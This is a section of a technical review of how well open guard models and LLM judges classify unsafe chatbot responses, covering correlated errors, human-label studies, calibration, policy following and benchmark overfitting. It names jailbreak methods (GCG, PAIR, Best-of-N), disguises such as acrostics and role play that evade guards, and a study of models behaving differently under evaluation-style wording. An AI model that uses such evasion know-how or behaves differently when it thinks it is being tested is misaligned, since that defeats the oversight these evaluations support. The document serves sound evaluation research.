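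Open guards can easily learn the same errors because many build on Llama or Qwen models, several share public training prompts, and language models labelled much of their training data. WildGuard may have picked up some of the GPT family's tendencies, since its developers had GPT-4 check many of its training labels, yet Wang and colleagues treat it as independent of their GPT judge because it builds on a Mistral model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes the general point that models from different sources can share training data, design choices or evaluation pipelines, which makes one model less useful as a check on another.

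The best-known research on shared errors covers general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

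The 60% figure doesn't apply to guards. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for guards is how often both are wrong on the same item, compared with what their accuracies would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that reduces to this comparison for yes/no verdicts. It has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is calculated from the models' accuracies instead of how often they output "yes", so it requires labels.

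Goel and colleagues also found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The test used academic questions, and none of the judges was a guard model.

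Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The reference labels were majority votes among 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

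The closest study to the guard problem is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, because their 15 open models gave true/false verdicts on fixed claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p_1 × p_2 + ρ√(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2)).

For the models' written answers, ρ averaged about 0.25, above the 0.19 at which our three-guard estimates stopped separating the best guard from the others. Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, the shared error rate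 rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of diversity.

None of this work measures how strongly the errors of two open guards are correlated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that nobody had tested whether any pair of chatbot safeguards fails on different inputs, and its own experiment included only one guard model. Guards are fine-tuned language models with overlapping training data, so the correlation is probably not near zero, but it could be higher or lower than 0.25.

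### The same judges in different scenarios

Agreement also depends on what the models are judging. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 and two general models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, judge 200 responses in each of several scenarios. The average kappa across the three pairs of models was 0.835 for jailbreaks, 0.716 when the chatbot had been given a different persona, and 0.436 when users pressed it over several turns to agree with them.

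The average kappa of 0.436 combines different levels of agreement. The two general models had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while Llama Guard had 0.24 with one and 0.28 with the other. Llama Guard and Llama-3.3-70B come from the same company, so having the same developer didn't guarantee agreement here.

The evidence that this scenario confuses guards is thin. Li and colleagues report that only two of the 200 responses had an unsafe label and that the judges disagreed on six. All the published figures fit a case where Llama Guard flagged five responses, one general model flagged three, the other flagged two of those three, and all three judges flagged only one response in common. Each pair would then agree on at least 97% of the responses. If Llama Guard had also flagged the other response that both general models flagged, the average kappa would have risen from 0.44 to about 0.57. An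 evaluator who reports kappa on such a rare class should also report the counts.

A perfect kappa can be just as uninformative. In another scenario, every pair had a kappa of exactly 1. Li and colleagues call this result degenerate and don't count it as evidence of independent agreement.

Li and colleagues also had to avoid scoring judges against their own labels. When Llama Guard was scored on labels it had supplied, its AUC was 1.00 by construction. A leave-one-out consensus removes the most direct form of this problem by scoring each judge against labels derived from the other judges' votes. Li and colleagues note that the remaining judges may still share errors.

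That limit is serious for our three guards. The evaluator scores the best guard against the consensus of the two copies, which it matches 74% of the time. The evaluator scores each copy on the items where the best guard and the other copy agree, and the copy matches 100% of them. These are the same scores the formula gave. Removing a guard's own vote doesn't help if its copy still votes, so the evaluator should leave out every guard that has the same base model or labelling source as the guard being scored, though that may leave very few votes.

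### A finding that depended on the judge

Replacing one judge with another can change a study's conclusion. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether open models behave differently when a prompt is worded as part of a safety evaluation or as a live user's request. They used 20 pairs of reworded requests and generated 5,040 answers from six models. A general-purpose Qwen model judged whether each answer provided the harmful help requested.

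With Qwen as the judge, OLMo-3-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave fewer harmful answers under the evaluation wording. Three of the other four instruction-trained models differed significantly from it, giving more harmful answers under that wording. When Burnat and Davidson used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, only one of those three differences remained significant. OLMo-3-Instruct's rate of harmful answers still fell, by 2.5 percentage points compared with 3.6 under Qwen.

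Under the second judge, the three differences kept their direction but shrank to about a third of their size. With 20 pairs of requests, it is hard to distinguish a small effect from none. A reader who saw only the first set of results would have been much too confident that the models differ.

Kappa between the judges ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 across the six models and was close to zero for three of them. The judges seem to have disagreed mainly because they applied different criteria. Llama Guard flagged some refusals because they named the dangerous subject, such as a reply declining to help make a firearm untraceable. Qwen flagged general explanations of lock-picking that Llama Guard passed. For OLMo-3-Instruct, where kappa was highest, Llama Guard flagged 124 answers and Qwen flagged 48. The reported kappa implies that about 40 answers were flagged by both, so Llama Guard flagged most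 of the answers Qwen did and many others.

Even that kappa of 0.42 may overstate the agreement. Llama Guard flagged 45% of the empty answers, apparently because of the harmful requests that preceded them, so Burnat and Davidson changed all its verdicts on empty answers to "safe". About half of OLMo-3-Instruct's answers to the more harmful requests were empty. The correction is sensible, since an empty answer can't help anyone, but agreement on those answers reflects the researchers' rule rather than Llama Guard's judgment.

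### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement between two guards proves more about their errors than agreement does. If a policy gives one right answer for each item, exactly one guard is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If two guards agree on 74% of items, their error rates add up to at least 26%, and at least one guard is wrong on 13% or more. This holds whether or not their errors are correlated. Agreement gives no similar guarantee, since two guards that always agree could both be wrong every time. The bound doesn't hold when the guards apply different policies, as Llama Guard and Qwen did.

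A team with limited time for human review can start with the items its guards disagree on. Suppose two guards like our example guard, each with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, classify 10,000 messages, 1% of them unsafe. The next table uses the formula from Gorbett and colleagues to show what reviewers would find.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages that both guards flag | 64 | 69 |
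| Unsafe messages that only one guard flags | 32 | 22 |
| Unsafe messages that both guards miss | 4 | 9 |
| Safe messages that only one guard flags | 940 | 658 |

With correlated errors, the guards disagree on about 680 messages instead of 970, but they jointly miss more than twice as many unsafe messages. Each guard misses 20 unsafe messages, of which the other catches 16 when errors are independent and only 11 when they are correlated. A team watching only the disagreement rate might think its guards had improved.

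Asking each model two opposite questions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The check detects these 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where the models are wrong but consistent. An evaluator could try this with guards that take a question, such as Shieldstral, by asking whether a message promotes violence and then whether it is free of such content. A guard with a fixed taxonomy can't be asked the second question.

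Another option is to predict which verdicts are wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models that read a message and a guard's verdict and estimate whether the verdict is correct, and tests them on Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a model could flag suspicious items even when every guard agrees, but it must be trained on verdicts already labelled right or wrong. It may also work less well on new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted, and its AUC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64–0.66 on unfamiliar ones.

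Reviewers therefore also need a large random sample of the items on which the guards agree. In the correlated case above, both guards pass about 9,085 messages, including the 9 unsafe ones. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 9,085, they will most likely find nothing unsafe. They could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the unsafe share is below about 1%, which still allows for around 90 missed messages.

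## How well guard models judge when people check them

The most direct way to measure a guard's accuracy is to have people label the same responses. Researchers who did this report accuracies from 93% down to little better than guessing, with Llama Guard 3 at both ends of the range. Much of the difference depends on which responses people labelled.

### The same answers in three styles

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges on 100 chatbot answers from a public JailbreakBench dataset. Half were unsafe by majority vote of three annotators. A language model then rewrote each answer as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A person labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts, and matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. A good judge's verdicts should therefore have stayed almost the same.

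| Judge | Unsafe answers missed (of 50): original | Bullet points | News | Story | Safe answers flagged (of 50): original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 → 9 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 → 2 |

The story style raised the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier by 24 percentage points. WildGuard's rose by 10 points according to the results table, though the text gives 12. The 10-point rise is only five answers, which could just about be chance.

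The three judges that missed more unsafe stories also flagged fewer safe ones. The story style seems to have made them less likely to flag anything, so a lower threshold might catch some of the unsafe stories they missed. But an evaluator comparing chatbots would normally use one threshold for all of them. If two chatbots gave equally many harmful answers and one wrote in a narrative style, HarmBench's classifier would catch about 88% of the harmful answers from the plainer chatbot and 64% from the narrative one. The narrative chatbot would then look safer.

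Eiras and colleagues also tested the judges on answers altered to fool them. One kind of alteration made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, miss every unsafe answer. A judge's accuracy on unaltered answers is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists manipulation.

On the original answers, WildGuard was right 93% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time. These figures may be too high, because both guards came out after the dataset and may have been trained on it or on similar data.

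### Four judges and 6,642 labelled responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much bleaker conclusion with a larger sample. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tried to get four open chatbots to answer them: two Gemma models with 1 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. The paper mentions "four attack methods" at one point but describes five:

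- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
- GCG adds a string of characters, found by automatic search, to the request.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's score to guide it.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of the request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

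A judge from the StrongREJECT project scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5, using a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. A response counted as harmful if it was rated at or above the middle of the scale, where the chatbot gives some relevant help with caveats, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators through the company Labelbox to label another 4,272. The total is 6,642, so the 6,442 given elsewhere in the paper is presumably a typo. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them about whether the response was harmful.

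A more important error is that the paper swaps two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts add up to 6,642, which makes the harmful share 22%. The paper's description of the scores supports the counts, since it says that there were fewer responses at each step towards the harmful end of the scale. People therefore considered only 22% of the labelled responses harmful, although StrongREJECT's judge had flagged all of them. The paper also calls the sample "relatively balanced", but one group is more than three times the size of the other.

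Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Aegis Guard, HarmBench's classifier and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful and half harmless for each pair of attack and chatbot, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

The guard models' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and chatbot. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama's responses to direct prompts but 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The smaller chatbots' responses were slightly harder to judge. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUC was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, where 0.5 is chance.

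Accuracy also varied by topic. The judges averaged 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which the researchers released as a more reliable test called ReliableBench. But they chose those 41 because the judges had done well on them, so the average was bound to rise. They would need to test the judges on new responses to the same requests to show how much of the improvement lasts.

The human labels also confirm that judges can make the same mistakes. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual, and one judge was right only 17% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the remaining judge's accuracy would have stayed near its usual level. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, which no measure of agreement would have revealed.

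### Correcting the success rate of an attack

Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses it produced. Schwinn and colleagues correct this for false alarms by multiplying by the judge's precision:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision.

If a judge flags at least one response for 80 of 100 requests, and a quarter of its flags are correct, the corrected success rate is 80% × 0.25 = 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. It makes thousands of attempts, so the judge has thousands of chances to flag a response wrongly.

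The correction is probably too harsh on Best-of-N, though. Precision describes single responses, while the success rate describes requests, and a request may have many flagged responses. If each of n flagged responses has an independent chance P of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

If P is 25% and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 25% for one flagged response and 94% for ten. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misreads one response to a request may misread the next in the same way, so the true chance for ten is probably between 25% and 94%. Schwinn and colleagues plot this chance and recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request, which is sounder than the calculation.

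The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed. For single responses, the full formula is

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

If a judge flags 10% of responses and has 50% precision and 50% recall, correcting for precision alone gives a rate of 5%, but the true rate is 10%. Schwinn and colleagues could not estimate recall because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had passed.

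### A sample of another judge's flags

This way of choosing responses makes the sample hard to judge. Most attacks fail, and most failures are plain refusals that almost any judge would classify as safe. StrongREJECT's judge had already removed most of these, so at least one judge had wrongly rated each remaining harmless response as harmful.

Suppose a first judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and a second judge is right on 55% of those 1,000 and 99% of the other 9,000. The second judge is then right on 9,460 responses, or 94.6%. A study of only the flagged responses would find it 55% accurate, close to chance, while a study of a random sample of all 10,000 would find it about 95% accurate. The two papers' results for Llama Guard 3 could therefore both be accurate.

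The selection probably also exaggerates how often the judges fail together, since it gathers responses that mislead judges. A guard gets no credit for detecting harm that StrongREJECT's judge misses. Schwinn and colleagues left out the responses that judge passed because nearly all of them would have been harmless and labelling them would have used up the budget. But a random sample of a few hundred would have given a rough limit on how many harmful responses it missed.

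The finding still matters for anyone who wants one guard to check another, because the second guard would get this kind of sample, as the reviewing model in OpenAI's internal system does. The four judges in this study could barely tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion better than the paper's general claim that judges perform close to chance in adversarial tests.

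### Seven guards on Chinese answers

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid the selection problem by labelling every response, but models did most of the labelling. They built C-SafeQA, a Chinese test based on a company's private safety policy. They split the policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement about each, making 538 basic prompts. They then disguised these in 21 ways, such as role play, encoding and translation, to make another 8,877. Four open chatbots each answered all 9,415 prompts, producing 37,660 prompt-response pairs.

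DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each classified every pair as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label became the reference label, and three safety experts checked a random 20% of these cases. Otherwise Claude Opus 4.8 decided, and the experts checked 40% of the cases where two models had agreed and 80% of those where all three had differed. The experts labelled each case independently before conferring, and their decision replaced the models' label.

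The next table shows how well seven guards judged responses to disguised prompts. About 20% of these responses were unsafe. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of responses each guard would report as unsafe.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | Share reported as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24% |
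| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 15% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15% |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7% |

A researcher would report that 7% of the responses were unsafe using WildGuard as the judge, but 24% using Qwen3Guard applied strictly. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the reference figure of 20%, but partly because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Only 56% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

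Most of these differences don't show up in accuracy. Every guard except PolyGuard judged between 80% and 84% of the responses correctly, and a guard that never flagged anything would have been correct on about 80%.

PolyGuard flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing. It may have been judging the prompts more than the responses. Prompts that look dangerous, such as well-known role-play jailbreaks, mostly led to refusals, while harmless-looking puzzles often led to unsafe answers. PolyGuard flagged at least 98% of the safe responses to three kinds of role-play prompt. Yang and colleagues published each guard's raw output, so someone could check whether PolyGuard or the code that read its verdicts caused this result.

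Two of the disguises, both using acrostics, account for almost a quarter of the unsafe responses. In an acrostic, the first characters of successive lines spell out a hidden phrase. No guard caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses to one disguise or 26% to the other. Without them, YuFeng-XGuard's recall rises from 64% to somewhere between 77% and 84%. The higher figure is more relevant to a product whose users rarely write acrostics.

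Some of the misses probably come from differences in policy. In one example, a chatbot translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says talk of its dangers only causes panic. The reference label is "unsafe", because under the company's policy a faithful translation repeats the harmful message. YuFeng-XGuard passed the translation, as many products would. Yang and colleagues ran each guard with its developer's recommended input format rather than with the company's policy.

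The reference labels can also be wrong. If all three models misread a response in the same way, there was only a 20% chance that an expert would check it, and a guard that judged it correctly would probably be marked wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the experts overruled a unanimous label, which would have shown how common these errors were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their process can miss errors the models share. However, none of the seven guards helped to make the labels, so no guard was scored against its own verdicts.

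### Harms outside a guard's coverage

A guard can also miss harm because its developers never trained it to detect that kind. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), four guards classified the same items, about 200 from each of six public datasets, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. The items kept their original labels, some assigned by people and some by models.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
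|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis Guard | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of six general models | 18.2% | 32.9% |

Hu concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general models, but several miss more harm outside their documented coverage. ShieldGemma, the clearest case, has a policy covering four types of harm and missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. Its threshold may also have contributed, since ShieldGemma has done badly in other tests where the threshold seemed too high. WildGuard and Aegis Guard missed the least, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six datasets.

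The comparison with general models makes guards look better than they should, because one general model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged over 80% of the harmless items. Without it, the general models' average false alarm rate falls from 33% to about 23%. The largest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, had no special training for the task. It missed about 9% of harmful items, slightly fewer than WildGuard, but flagged about 20% of harmless ones, which is more than WildGuard did.

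### How far to trust a guard's confidence

If a guard's confidence were reliable, an evaluator could accept its confident verdicts and have people check the rest. Researchers test this by sorting verdicts into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

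where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 76% are right, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 0 = 15.2 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards and found similar results for the better ones. The average error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard, and on responses from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of HarmBench's classifiers. The guards were usually overconfident. On WildGuard's test prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

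On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues see as a reason to doubt its reliability. But overconfidence can't explain most of that error. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the calibration error. At least 21 points must therefore come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. If the published figures are correct, WildGuard was mostly underconfident, which is a much less serious fault in a judge than giving wrong verdicts with high confidence.

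Temperature scaling, a simple correction, often improves calibration. The evaluator divides the guard's token scores by a number T, chosen on labelled data, before turning them into a probability. If "unsafe" scores 3 points higher than "safe", the guard's confidence is 95%. With T = 3, the difference shrinks to 1 and the confidence to 73%. Scaling doesn't change the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 or the order of the items. Hu used it to reduce general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Before scaling, the four guards Hu tested had errors of 8% to 18%, below the general models' average of about 21%.

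Good calibration doesn't make a model a good judge. OLMo-2-7B, a general model, had the lowest calibration error of the five that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Its confidence was also a poor guide to which verdicts needed checking. If people judged the half of the items on which it was least confident, its error rate on the other half would be 25%, compared with 32% on all items. For Gemma-2-9B, the same review would cut the rate from 17% to 8%. An evaluator should therefore test whether a guard's low-confidence verdicts contain most of its mistakes before deciding which items people will read.

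### Whether judges follow a changed policy

A guard can be confident and accurate without using the policy in its input, because most test policies resemble what the models learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* by changing the policy given to 13 judges: ten general models and three guards (Llama Guard 4, a Nemotron guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard).

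Annotators had labelled 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean by type of harm and severity, so the researchers could determine the right answer under any policy built from those labels. One altered policy classed everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services.

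The judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts under the altered policies, but on average they changed only about 5%. Even if every change was correct, they made only about a third of the changes they should have. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, so they had probably been relying on their training rather than the policy.

The judges could understand the altered rules. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked for category "A" or "B" instead of "unsafe" or "safe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also scored above 95% with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Llama Guard 4 and the Nemotron guard did significantly worse, perhaps because their safety training had fixed the meaning of "unsafe" more firmly.

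This also helps explain why gpt-oss-safeguard did so well with the English policies in the UbuntuGuard test. Those policies covered new subjects, but they may seldom have contradicted what the model had already learned. The 5% figure is an average over all 13 judges, so it doesn't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard follows an altered policy. The judges also had to answer without an explanation and within 512 tokens, which could put guards that reason before answering at a disadvantage.

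An evaluator who uses a guard as a judge can run a small version of this experiment by reversing one rule, picking 50 items whose correct label changes as a result, and counting how many verdicts change. If few do, the guard is probably applying its own policy, and its disagreements with another guard are weak evidence of which one follows the evaluator's rules.

### AILuminate's combined evaluator

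The strongest case for using guards as judges comes from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, because it combined several guards and tuned them on human labels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes its initial approach, which used only Llama Guard to decide whether each chatbot response was unsafe. Three people labelled 1,320 of the responses and all agreed on 85.4% of them, but Llama Guard matched the majority label on only 70.4%. Because people applied the rules fairly consistently, unclear rules explain only part of Llama Guard's errors.

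For the next version, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of evaluators that includes ordinary guards, fine-tuned models and general models with special instructions. To build it, MLCommons collected several chatbots' responses to practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three raters judged each response, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons then fine-tuned evaluators on these labels.

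It also adjusted how cautious each evaluator is, using the entropy of its verdict. For an evaluator that gives "unsafe" a probability p, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.20 when p is 95%, so a high value means the verdict is uncertain. A system could, for instance, change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" when its entropy exceeds a threshold.

A final step combines the evaluators' verdicts into one. MLCommons chose the method that gave the fewest false "safe" verdicts and the most repeatable results. People can check a sample of the results. MLCommons keeps the exact method secret so that developers can't design a chatbot to get a perfect score, but this also prevents outsiders from testing the method.

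Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging several judges' scores didn't help, but their result doesn't refute MLCommons's approach. They combined judges as released and tested them on responses chosen for their difficulty, whereas MLCommons trained its evaluators on human labels for the kind of response they would judge. But we can't tell how much MLCommons's combination improved on the 70.4%, because *AILuminate* gives no miss or false alarm rates in its discussion of evaluator quality.

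It does state that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark, and that avoiding false "safe" verdicts has led to many false "unsafe" ones. MLCommons partly deals with this by dividing a chatbot's share of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair", and above 3 "Poor". The same evaluators judge the reference system, which Ghosh and colleagues argue makes the bias affect grades much less.

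This works less well than it seems because false alarms add a similar amount to both chatbots' shares, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the combined evaluator has 95% recall and a 3% false positive rate.

| Chatbot | True unsafe share | True ratio and grade | Measured share | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.0 | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| Safer chatbot | 0.25% | 0.25, Very Good | 3.2% | 0.8, Good |
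| Less safe chatbot | 4% | 4.0, Poor | 6.7% | 1.7, Fair |

Both chatbots get a grade closer to the middle than they should, but they are ranked in the right order. The top grade, "Excellent", is a bigger problem because it requires a measured share of at most 0.1%. With a false positive rate of 3%, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a measured share of about 3% and miss that grade.

The bias may also differ between chatbots. Eiras and colleagues found that style alone can change a judge's error rates, so a chatbot could get a better or worse grade just because it writes differently from the reference. To correct for this, MLCommons would need to have people label a random sample of each chatbot's responses, including ones the evaluators passed, and then estimate recall and the false positive rate separately for each chatbot.

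## How shared evaluation suites limit overfitting

AILuminate uses the same evaluators for every chatbot, and several groups have likewise built shared tests for guard models. A developer who picks the test sets, the policy and the threshold can usually find a combination that ranks the new guard first. A shared suite removes some of those choices, but it can't undo the effects of training on the test data, and most suites consist of public datasets that any developer can download.

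### Forty datasets and one library

Bassani and Sanchez assembled GuardBench because earlier papers compared guards on only a few datasets. They considered over 100 datasets and used written rules to choose 35. One rule excluded datasets labelled by automated tools, such as RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied 85% of the items in the 14-guard comparison. Another excluded posts from social networks, because people write differently to a chatbot. They also excluded jailbreaks, keeping only the plain requests from jailbreak datasets, so a good GuardBench score is weak evidence that a guard catches disguised prompts.

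To use GuardBench's software library, a researcher writes one function that takes a text and returns a verdict. The library downloads the datasets, converts their labels to "safe" or "unsafe", runs the function on every item and saves the verdicts. Two teams that use it therefore test against the same labels, even for messy data. For example, GuardBench's version of BeaverTails has 11,088 items, one for each distinct pair. The library has presumably merged the duplicates, so everyone who uses it handles pairs with conflicting labels in the same way. The researcher's function still contains the policy, the threshold and the rule for unreadable outputs, so a second team needs that function to repeat the result.

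Testing guards on many datasets shows which ones do well on only one. Toxic Chat T5, a small guard trained on ToxicChat, had the highest F1 of 12 models on that dataset, at 0.822. It came sixth on OpenAI's moderation set, seventh on XSTest and last on DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless statements. A developer who published only the ToxicChat result could have called it the best open guard.

Bassani and Sanchez put an asterisk next to a model's score on a dataset if the model had trained on the training part of that dataset. They marked the ToxicChat scores of two guard models, Toxic Chat T5 and MD-Judge, and MD-Judge's score on BeaverTails. They also describe two models as fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but left both models' ToxiGen scores unmarked. If careful researchers can miss such cases among a dozen models, a missing asterisk is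 weak evidence that a model did not train on the dataset.

The 40 datasets also amount to fewer than 40 independent tests. Bassani and Sanchez made the last five, all of which reuse prompts from earlier datasets, and four of these are translations. For the fifth, UnsafeQA, they had a model without safety training write safe and unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, then checked a sample by hand. A guard model trained on one of the original sources could therefore score higher on several of the 40 datasets.

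### A general model as a control

Bassani and Sanchez also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chatbot model not fine-tuned as a guard. When they gave it the policy written for MD-Judge, which is built on a Mistral model of the same size, it beat MD-Judge on 20 of the 40 sets and tied on one. Four of the wins were on the translated sets, which contain the same prompts. They conclude that the available training data may be too weak to improve much on a general model with a good policy.

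The comparison also gives a rough estimate of overfitting. Both models used the same policy, so most of the difference between them should come from MD-Judge's fine-tuning, which included the training splits of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Across GuardBench's 17 English datasets scored by F1, we can compare MD-Judge's lead on ToxicChat and BeaverTails with its lead on the rest.

| English test sets | MD-Judge | Mistral with the same policy | MD-Judge's lead |
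|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (familiar source) | 0.816 | 0.671 | 14.5 points |
| BeaverTails (familiar source) | 0.887 | 0.740 | 14.7 points |
| Average of the other 15 | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.9 points |

Under the earlier inflation model, familiarity adds about 14 points. This estimate is uncertain. MD-Judge's lead on the other 15 sets ranged from −22 to +25 points, with a standard deviation of about 11, so two leads of nearly 15 points could be partly luck. Training on the two sources may also have improved MD-Judge in ways that the other 15 sets don't test.

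A general model is an imperfect control because its web training data may include public test sets. Still, running one takes little compute, and developers rarely report the results. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* is an exception. It gives F1 scores on two public sets for OpenAI's guards and for the general models it fine-tuned them from.

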